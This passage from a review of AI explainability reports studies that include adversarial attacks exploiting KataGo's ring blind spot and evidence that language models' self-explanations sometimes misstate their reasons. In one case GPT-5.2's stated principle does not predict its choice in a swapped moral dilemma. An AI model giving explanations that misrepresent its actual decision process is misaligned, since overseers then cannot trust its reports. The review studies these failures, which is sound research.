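Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

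| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The new puzzles tested whether the players could choose AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen, so the improvement is some evidence that the examples conveyed part of its strategy.

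The evidence is limited, though. Each grandmaster saw only four puzzles per concept before the lesson and about four after it, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison with random positions helps to rule this out for the student networks, but there was no such comparison for the grandmasters.

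The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, with no names or descriptions of the concepts, so the study is also not an example of explanation in words. Schut and colleagues chose this method partly to avoid the failures of generated explanations. Their own attempt to describe one concept shows the difficulty, because the description could fit many good chess moves. They write that the concept seems to use tactical ideas that exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, and that it often improves the placement of the pieces.

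A position that illustrates the concept is much more specific. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has moved and Black's king is weaker. In a later variation, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better because of the pawn on h6, but would have a losing position if the pawn weren't there.

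A beginner could follow this explanation of one position. But the concept is what that position shares with the other prototypes, and Schut and colleagues admit that the connection may not be clear. In another position with the same concept, White prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. World champions can sometimes learn such a pattern from a few examples because they already know the usual plans and can see how AlphaZero departs from them. The study gives no reason to expect that a beginner could do the same, or that a language model could put the pattern into words.

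### Move 37

AlphaGo's Move 37 is the best-known case of an AI idea that people struggled to explain. Schut and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines have.

AlphaGo chose Move 37 despite the one-in-10,000 chance that a human would play it, so its calculations must have rated the move above more usual ones. The low probability does not show whether the move was brilliant or a blunder, since people may rarely play either. The move's strength does not show where it came from either. It could have come from any of the three possible sources of superhuman play that Schut and colleagues list: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack.

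A commentator might say that AlphaGo played a stone to help in a fight elsewhere on the board. There would be good evidence for this if AlphaGo's expected continuation included the fight, and if AlphaGo favored the move less when the stones that made the fight possible were removed.

### Rings of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and judging which groups are alive is one of the game's basic skills. Superhuman programs judge this extremely well in ordinary games but can fail badly when a group forms a closed ring.

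*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes an attacking program that beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 94 of 100 games. The researchers found two weaknesses. In one, the attacker led KataGo to build a ring of stones that it apparently judged to be safe, then captured the ring. More calculation does not reliably prevent this attack, which can work even when KataGo uses ten million search steps per move, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

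KataGo may leave a group of stones alone even when the group is a ring that the opponent is about to capture. A commentator who had watched thousands of KataGo's ordinary games might write, "It leaves this group alone because it knows the group is alive," which would fit those games but not the ring. "It leaves this group alone because its network rates the group as safe" would be closer to the truth in both cases. The two explanations sound almost the same to a beginner, and ordinary games give no reason to prefer one over the other.

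A probe could mislead in the same way. If researchers trained and tested a probe for "this group is alive" on ordinary games, it might be almost perfectly accurate, because KataGo is nearly always right about that in such games. The test would contain too few rings to reveal that the network had learned something narrower than the human concept.

KataGo's developer has tried to fix the weakness by adding such positions to its training. This worked against the original attack but not against new ones. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that a new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 27% when it used 65,536. The developer then added positions from that attack to the training as well. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against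 the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 steps.

All the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, so the researchers also tested whether this type of network caused the weakness. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program came close to superhuman strength but was still vulnerable to the original attack. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer notes that two attacks with different names both still rely on rings.

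These results suggest that the extra training taught KataGo about particular kinds of ring without giving it a concept of life and death that covers them all. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that people can handle the new shapes easily, because the human rule for capturing stones is the same whether or not a group forms a ring. A much better explanation for a beginner would be that KataGo is very good at judging which groups are alive but can be badly wrong about rings. The part about rings is easy to understand, but researchers discovered it only by training programs to beat KataGo.

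## Explaining an agent from its behaviour alone

An explanation is underdetermined when the evidence fits other explanations equally well. For example, KataGo's ordinary games fit two different explanations of why it leaves a group of stones alone. An explainer that sees only recorded actions often has to choose between such explanations, and it usually chooses based on what it expects an agent of that kind to do.

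### Many policies fit one record

Suppose the maze agent has four possible moves in every square, and the record shows its move in all but ten of them. More than a million policies (4¹⁰) match that record and differ only in the ten missing squares. Even a complete record would not establish how the agent chooses its moves.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) show this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* with a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal driver, changing only the random starting point of the training. Using a model checker, a program that works through every situation a network can reach, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically over five jobs. But some of these 82 were more sensitive to small changes in the fuel level than in the taxi's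 horizontal position, and others were the reverse.

Sensitivity is only a rough guide to a network's reasons, but the hidden differences also changed what the taxis did on longer tasks. Gross and colleagues gave seven jobs to five networks that had always completed five. One network still always finished, one finished 94% of the time, one finished 18% of the time, and two never finished. An explanation based only on how the networks behaved with five jobs could not have distinguished between them.

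According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if the observer sees everything, the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer can design new environments to test it in. These are strong assumptions. An explainer with a fixed record of behaviour can't design new environments, and people often want explanations because an agent may not be behaving optimally.

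When a language model lacks the evidence it needs to explain behaviour, it may indicate that the evidence is missing or it may guess. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gave a language model records of actions and observations without the rewards. In a grid world with lava, the model worked out the structure but called the lava an "unclear entity", which was reasonable because nothing in the record showed that lava was harmful. In Minesweeper, the model never worked out the task, and in one run it mistook it for a card-matching game like Memory.

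### From a decision tree to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, give the language model a surrogate model of the agent to work from. Their surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Trees are the usual choice for this job: *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 34 works that build a readable surrogate of a policy, and half of them use trees. The method has three steps:

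1. **Imitate the agent.** A program fits a tree to the agent's recorded situations and actions. It then lets the tree act, adds the situations the tree gets into, with the agent's choices there, and fits the tree again. Without these extra rounds, a small mistake could take the tree into situations it had never learned to handle.
2. **Extract the path.** For the action to be explained, the program follows the tree's questions from the top down and keeps the answers as a list of rules.
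3. **Put the path into words.** A language model receives the rules of the task, a note on how to read the path, three worked examples, the path itself and the agent's action. It then writes the explanation.

The extra rounds in the first step need slightly more than recorded runs, because someone has to query the agent to find out what it would do in the new situations. An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), fitted the tree to recorded runs alone.

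The third step leaves the language model more freedom than it may seem to. In one worked example, an engineer in a disaster zone moves east from room (0, 2) to room (1, 2). The path contains 32 rules, such as "room (0,1) doesn't contain rubble", and two of them indicate rubble further east. In the example explanation, a human expert attributes the move to the rubble in room (2, 2). This is sensible, but the path doesn't mark that rule as more important than the other 31, so the expert had to pick it out.

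### One step east

The engineer comes from the main test, a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms. The engineer removes rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' strategies by hand, so they knew the right answers. A "Rescue" agent deals with rubble or victims as soon as it finds them, while a "Search" agent explores every room first.

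In one situation, the engineer is in room (1, 0) and moves east. A Rescue engineer and a Search engineer would both make this move, but they would act differently on the next turn. "It went east to clear rubble" and "It went east to explore" therefore fit the observed step equally well, though only one is true of a given engineer. The tree can distinguish the two explanations because it was fitted to many of that engineer's decisions. Its path mostly tests where the rubble is for a Rescue engineer, and which rooms are still unexplored for a Search engineer.

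Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 explain ambiguous steps like this one, giving it the rule path, a sample of the agent's raw situations and actions, or only the current situation and action. They also tested a third kind of agent, which followed a fixed route and ignored rubble and victims. The table shows how often the explanation identified the agent's strategy.

| Agent | Rule path | Raw records | No record |
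|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous steps | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous steps | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that the agent was there to rescue, and it gave much the same answer whatever the agent was doing. Its 70% score for Rescue agents with no record therefore does not show that it understood their strategy. A test using only Rescue agents would have made it look fairly good. The raw records contained evidence about the agent's strategy, but GPT-4 did not use it to correct the assumption.

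Each figure for the ambiguous steps covers only 20 explanations, but the difference between 18 correct and none is far too large to be due to chance. But the prompt may have encouraged the assumption. It described the task as a search and rescue game, and a worked example for the conditions without a path attributed an engineer's move to the closest rubble. Explanations generated with the path were also less accurate on details. For Search agents at ambiguous steps, they gave the right kind of goal 80% of the time but the right room only 35% of the time.

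A correct prediction can come with a false explanation. Given raw records, GPT-4 correctly predicted the fixed-route agent's next action 65% of the time because it detected that the agent kept moving north and south, but it never gave the right reason for the action.

Newer language models differ in how much they revise their assumptions when given evidence. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, showed four models part or all of an agent's actions and asked which of several listed goals the agent was pursuing. As the share of actions shown rose from 10% to 100%, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 44%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 47% to 79%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, rose from 67% to 97%, close to the 99% of a conventional program that counts the steps each goal requires. The 67% overstates its ability, because an answer counted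 as correct if it included the true goal, and GPT-OSS-20B named about five goals per problem when shown 10% of the actions.

So GPT-4's inability to drop the assumption is not a fixed limit of language models. But Gusmão and colleagues gave the models a list of possible goals that always included the right one, and an explainer of an unfamiliar agent would not have such a list. GPT-4o's written justifications also often contradicted the scores it had just given the goals.

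### Fewer false statements

The rule path also reduced hallucinations. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), another earlier version of the work, gives the rates for the same kinds of agent. These are four of the conditions:

| Situation | Rule path | Raw records | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous step | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Search, goal several steps away | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Search, goal one step away | 8% | 38% | 32% |
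| Fixed route | 5% | 57% | 30% |

In three of the four, GPT-4 hallucinated more with raw records than with no record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was more cautious without a record, and so made fewer false statements but also identified fewer strategies. More data about an agent can therefore make an explanation worse if the explainer can't interpret the data.

The format may account for some of the difference. The path was in English sentences, but the raw records were rows of ones and zeros, because writing out every room would have made the prompt too long. GPT-4 may have misread the rows, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the surrogate from the benefit of readable text.

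Removing hallucinations does not make an explanation faithful. In an example Zhang and colleagues used to instruct study participants, a medic moves west into a room that contains a victim, and the explanation says the medic is going to rescue the victim. The victim is there, but the medic then walks past without helping. In their tests with GPT-4, they found no significant correlation between its hallucination rate and how accurately it predicted the agent's next action.

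*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) automates part of the fact-checking by testing language models on questions that a model checker can answer, such as whether an action is safe or optimal. A language model that fails these questions is unlikely to explain the agent well. But the questions only test its understanding of the task, so a model that passes may still be wrong about why the agent acted, as the medic example shows.

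### The right action for the wrong reason

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the agent:

fidelity = situations where tree and agent agree ÷ situations tested

Zhang and colleagues' trees scored between 83% and 100% in search and rescue, 78% in the video game Pac-Man and 75% in a grid world where the agent has to find an object. A tree can match most of an agent's individual actions and still reproduce its whole strategy poorly. If a tree agrees with an agent on 88% of actions and its errors are independent, it will match ten actions in a row only about 28% of the time.

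The system writes an explanation only when the tree picks the same action as the agent. This prevents some obvious errors, but it leaves about a fifth of Pac-Man's moves unexplained, and these may be the unusual moves that people most want to understand. Even when the actions match, the explanation may not give the agent's actual reason for the move.

If the maze agent's exit was always in the corner, a tree that tests whether the exit is above the agent and one that tests whether the corner is above it will both have perfect fidelity. The program that fits the tree has no information about the network's computation, so it may pick either test. If it picks the exit, the language model will write that the agent is heading for the exit, and every check against the record will support this. The tree is also limited to features that somebody has listed. If the network responds to something else,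 such as the colour of a wall, the tree will use whichever listed feature varies with it.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful. Their test shows only that the method can recover strategies that people wrote as simple priorities, which a decision tree can easily imitate. A trained network may not have a strategy of this kind.

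A surrogate can also agree with an agent on recorded states but behave differently when it acts by itself. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network balanced a pole on a moving cart by applying smoothly varying forces. A surrogate decision tree closely matched the network's choices on recorded states, but when it controlled the cart, it rapidly switched the direction of its push. A description based on the tree's rules would have missed the smoothness of the network's control.

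Raising fidelity often means enlarging the tree until nobody can read it. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports a tree with 100 end points that chose a power-grid agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Its choice was among the agent's top three in 99.9%, so most of its errors were the agent's second or third choice. For agents that communicate with each other, the trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) needed about 1,800 to 4,200 questions each. A single path through such a tree is still short, but it explains only one decision, not the strategy.

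### Replacing the tree

Some newer methods make the surrogate more compact. An ordinary tree tests one quantity at a time, so it needs many tests to trace a boundary that depends on two quantities together, such as a car's position and speed. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) allows each test to use a weighted sum of several quantities, then merges similar regions into a short list of rules. These rules imitate agents better than earlier surrogates do and contain fewer numbers. But a beginner may find one test of a weighted sum harder to understand than three tests of single quantities, and counting the numbers in the rules does not measure this difficulty.

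In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from an agent's recorded runs, using human-defined concepts. For each type of action, they measure how well the rules match the agent's behaviour. An explainer could use these measurements to warn readers that its account is reliable for turning, say, but not for braking.

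Trees and rules of this kind describe one situation at a time, but some agents work through stages. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) turns the recorded runs of a language-model agent that looks for security flaws into a diagram of stages and the steps between them. The diagram can show, for example, what the agent tends to do after an attempt fails. A language model helps decide which details of the runs to group together, so that model's biases can still influence the result.

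Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, deal with underdetermination more directly by keeping several explanations open. A language model writes many short programs that might have produced the recorded actions, and the method, ROTE, weights them by how well they fit:

weight of a program ∝ initial weight × probability it gives to the recorded actions

Each program predicts one action at a time. The method gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the other possible actions. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the method is comparing a Rescue program with a Search program for the engineer, who has five possible actions. Both programs predict a step east and the engineer takes it, so the method multiplies both weights by 0.9 and their ratio stays the same. At this point, an explainer using these weights could honestly report that both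 aims were still possible. If the engineer then removes rubble, which only the Rescue program predicted, the method multiplies the Rescue program's weight by 0.9 and the Search program's by 0.025. The ratio of Rescue's weight to Search's therefore grows by a factor of 36.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE's predictions, not explanations based on its programs. In a grid world where agents followed ten hand-written scripts, ROTE predicted their actions better than three other methods and not significantly worse than people did. Its programs also predicted actions in new environments, though less accurately. But ROTE still depends on which programs its language model writes, because it can't give any weight to a strategy that isn't among them.

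Another option is to make the agent readable. The agent in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) is a short program that chooses between scheduling rules by adding up weighted quantities. A language model can put the program into words, and software could then check that the text mentions only quantities in the program and gets the direction of each effect right. The explanation describes the policy directly instead of a surrogate, which largely removes the risk of matching the agent's actions for the wrong reason. This approach doesn't help explain an agent that already exists as a neural network.

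If the explainer can query the agent, it can also collect evidence that the record lacks. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates of medical prediction models by querying them. Its surrogates were more faithful than a human analyst's for 28 of 32 models, but they were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches, without a surrogate, for the smallest change to a situation that makes the agent act differently. For the engineer, that change might be removing the rubble to the east, a case the record may not contain.

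## Testing an explanation by predicting the agent

Anyone who can query an agent can test an explanation of it. If an explainer writes that the engineer went east to clear the rubble, a researcher can remove the rubble, run the engineer again and see whether it still goes east. Counterfactual simulation uses this idea to score explanations. A reader sees what the agent did in one situation, along with an explanation, and predicts what it will do in a changed situation, or counterfactual. The researchers then run the agent there and check the prediction. A prediction is correct only if it matches what the agent did, even when the agent made a mistake, whereas the chess students could score well with any good move.

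Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too, and if it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. But it answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to predict the wrong answer to the second question.

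### Accuracy, gain, precision and generality

Suppose an explainer writes that the maze agent "goes to the exit", and a reader has to predict the agent's first step in 20 altered versions of the maze. Without the explanation, the reader knows only what the agent did in the original maze and gets 12 right. With the explanation, the reader gets 16 right.

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

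The accuracy without an explanation matters because readers can often guess. The higher it is, the less room there is for improvement, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without) = 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50

The explanation halved the reader's errors. A reader who improved from 0.90 to 0.95 would have the same normalized gain despite making only one more correct prediction in 20. A gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the reader. If accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.50, for example, the normalized gain would be −0.25.

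Chen and colleagues use two other measures. One, precision, counts only the situations in which the explanation implies an answer. If five of the 20 mazes have no exit, "goes to the exit" implies nothing about them. If the agent takes the implied step in 12 of the other 15, precision is 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80. This leaves out the reader's other four correct predictions, which were guesses.

Generality measures how varied those 15 mazes are:

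generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of situations

If the mazes differ in size and layout, their average similarity might be 0.4, which gives a generality of 0.6. If they differ only in wall colour, the average might be 0.95 and the generality 0.05, and even perfect precision would tell us little about the agent. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends precision to open-ended writing by counting a prediction as correct if the model's text falls within the range the explanation led the reader to expect.

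People can disagree about what an explanation implies. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some judges thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would presumably compare lifespans again, but others thought it did not. The researchers therefore told judges to predict an answer only if the explanation logically entailed one, and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. This rule can penalise a model for an odd belief. If a model explains that "omnivores can use chopsticks" but doesn't classify pigs as omnivores, it will answer "no" for pigs. That answer is consistent with its explanation but not with what a person would infer from it. The rule still seems right for an explainer with a lay audience, because lay readers will fill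 the gaps in the same way.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's had 81% to 84%, while random guessing would score 50%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.01 to 0.02), although people agreed with one another about plausibility to some extent (0.39). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve their precision. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

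Precision is measured without a baseline, so a precise explanation may tell readers only what they could have guessed without it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) had already compared predictions with and without an explanation, and adjusted for explanations that give away the answer. *ALMANACS* (2023) compared predictions with and without explanations for four explanation methods and two small language models, and found that none of the methods improved predictions on average.

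### Heat maps of Atari agents

Researchers were drawing doubtful conclusions about agents before language models began to write explanations. A saliency map is a heat map of a game's screen that shows which areas an agent's network is most sensitive to. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that 11 papers had based on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy.

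Atrey and colleagues recommend restating each claim so that an experiment could prove it false. The claim should name what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what the agent does as a result. A researcher can then test the claim by changing the game itself, for instance by moving an object. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims this way in two Atari games.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map is bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had recognised a tunnel and the brightness showed this, the brightness should have stayed about the same. But it faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right, so it depended heavily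 on where the tunnel was.

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's results by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same, so nobody could have used them to predict which changes would do the most harm.

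The third claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to notice nearby enemies. It was based on enemies seeming brighter when they were close. Measurements from 1,000 frames showed no such pattern overall, and moving the enemies nearer or further away barely changed their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. Two of their three tests measured how the map responded, not how the agent acted, so they weaken the evidence for the claims more than they show the claims are false. A Breakout agent could aim at tunnels even if its saliency map is poor evidence of whether it does.

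### Faithful Agentic XAI

A language model can now choose tools of this kind, run them and turn their output into prose. Researchers call such systems agentic XAI, where XAI stands for "explainable AI". If a tool's output is misleading, the language model may turn it into a confident and well-written mistake. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, therefore have the language model test its draft on the agent before anyone reads it. Their method, FAX, works in five steps:

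1. **Write a draft.** The language model runs tools and drafts an explanation. One tool estimates how much each feature of the situation contributed to the action, and another picks out important moments in the game. Both can mislead.
2. **Split it into claims.** The language model breaks the draft into separate claims about the agent, each specific enough to test.
3. **Find the doubtful claims.** It marks claims that rest on unreliable tools or on its own general knowledge, and claims that contradict the situation, such as a mention of a missing item that the agent is in fact carrying.
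4. **Test them on the agent.** For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests and writes down what the agent should do if the claim is true. The main tool is state editing, which changes the recorded game state and runs the agent on the result. Another tool looks for a change that makes the agent act differently, and runs the agent to confirm it.
5. **Rewrite the explanation.** The language model keeps the claims that passed, and removes or rewrites the ones that the tests refuted. It leaves out inconclusive claims or states them with a warning.

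Suppose the draft claims that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. The language model can remove the iron from the game state and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX counts the claim as refuted. This could be a mistake, because the language model may have derived the wrong prediction from the claim. The agent sees only a small part of the map, so it may make pickaxes to prepare for iron that is still out of view.

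Kim, Mun and colleagues built a benchmark around Crafter, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and sleeps. They trained three agents, each with a different reward. The Diamond Seeker got extra reward for progress towards diamonds and the Item Hoarder for carrying more items, while the Pacifist lost reward for attacking monsters. An explainer that relies on how people usually play Crafter will therefore be wrong about at least some of what these agents do.

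The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a situation and a user's question. Ten questions ask why the agent does something, such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword. Eleven ask what it would do if something were different, ten ask when it would do a certain thing, such as sleep, and ten ask about its plans.

To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the game state and the action the agent should then take. Software makes each edit and runs the agent, and the faithfulness score is the share of predictions that come true.

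| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model alone | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no set procedure | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, fixed steps | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Fixed steps, then reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The language model alone wrote almost perfect prose but got the lowest faithfulness score. It also scored well on informativeness, which is a language model's estimate of how confidently a reader could use the text to predict the agent, whether or not the predictions would be right. A reader would have felt able to predict the agent but would usually have been wrong. Giving the model access to tools hardly helped, and the best of the other methods displayed the tools' output without any explanation in prose.

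Reflection did not help either. The language model reviewed its draft and chose what to keep, revise or remove, but could not run the agent. In a separate comparison that started from identical drafts, the text scored 0.18 both before and after reflection, while FAX scored 0.40. FAX beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The improvement therefore did not come from writing a second draft. It may not come entirely from testing claims, though, because FAX also used more data on the agent's behaviour. Kim, Mun and colleagues did not compare it with a version that could make as many extra queries without aiming them at particular claims. FAX used about 39,000 tokens per question, compared with 15,000 for the same procedure without the tests.

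### What a score of 0.46 means

The score of 0.46 counts correct predictions of the agent's exact actions, so it does not mean that 46% of what FAX writes is true. A true statement can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose an explanation correctly states that the Pacifist keeps away from monsters. The evaluator places a zombie on the agent's left and predicts that it will move right, but it moves up, so the prediction counts as wrong. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction, for example if the agent would have moved right anyway to collect some wood.

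The score also depends on which language model writes the predictions. With a smaller model, FAX scored 0.28 but still came first. Scores also varied between runs of the same model. FAX scored 0.46 in one run and 0.40 in another because the model wrote different predictions each time.

The evaluator bases its tests on what each explanation claims, so different explanations face different tests. An explanation that describes a few simple habits may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. This could favour FAX, whose final text can report the results of edits it has already tried. In a separate experiment with tables of data, the researchers gave only 0.3 of a point for a correct prediction that copied an edit from the explanation, but in Crafter they gave every correct prediction full credit. Kim, Mun and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of situations on which to test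 every explanation. Until then, the scores are better for comparing methods than for judging how far to trust a particular explanation. The researchers did not test whether reading FAX's text helped people predict the agents.

The choice of agent matters because, on a familiar task, an explainer can look faithful when it has only described what a sensible agent would do. In the experiment with tables, the agents were programs that predict diabetes, bad credit or reoffending from a person's record. The language model alone scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70, compared with 0.5 for chance. The language model probably did well because it had already learned the same patterns as these programs, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each program's data and retrained the program, the language model's score fell, while FAX's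 stayed about the same at 0.71.

### When a language model explains itself

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models' explanations of their own answers, including leading models from late 2025 such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions came from real records. For example, a model read a description of a patient, answered whether the patient had heart disease and explained why. It then answered the same question about another patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age and type of chest pain. Five other language models predicted the second answer, with and without seeing the explanation. The study used 7,000 such pairs of cases, from seven datasets on health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas.

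Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 35%, which means the explanations removed about a third of the errors. The weakest model, with 0.6 billion weights, had the smallest gain. Larger models did better up to a point, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

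The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so no explanation could have produced a normalized gain of 100%. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%. The explanations reached 36%, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

Some of the gain may have little to do with the reasons in the explanations. Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected a different answer to the second question. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor, compared with 12% to 20% with an explanation. A text that only made the first answer sound well founded might have had some of the same effect. The two strongest predictors made this error less often and gained only about 5 points from the explanations, compared with 11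 or 12 for the others.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle implies going straight in both cases, but a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

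The average also hides large differences between subjects, with a normalized gain of 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. For a few models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse, and the normalized gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%. Someone who had checked that model's explanations only on medical questions would have had good reason to trust them, but would then have been misled about its moral choices.

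### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models had any special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table shows the normalized gain for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
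|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short tenure, while Claude's also cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer tenure, the two models' predictions differed. All five predictors were right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

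Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, but the difference is small. The other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, even though each of those models was explaining its own answer, which happened to match that of the model being predicted. By the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for people, only the remaining few points are evidence of self-knowledge. Some of those points may come from models rereading the reasoning they wrote before answering, although the Gemma models, which write no such reasoning, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

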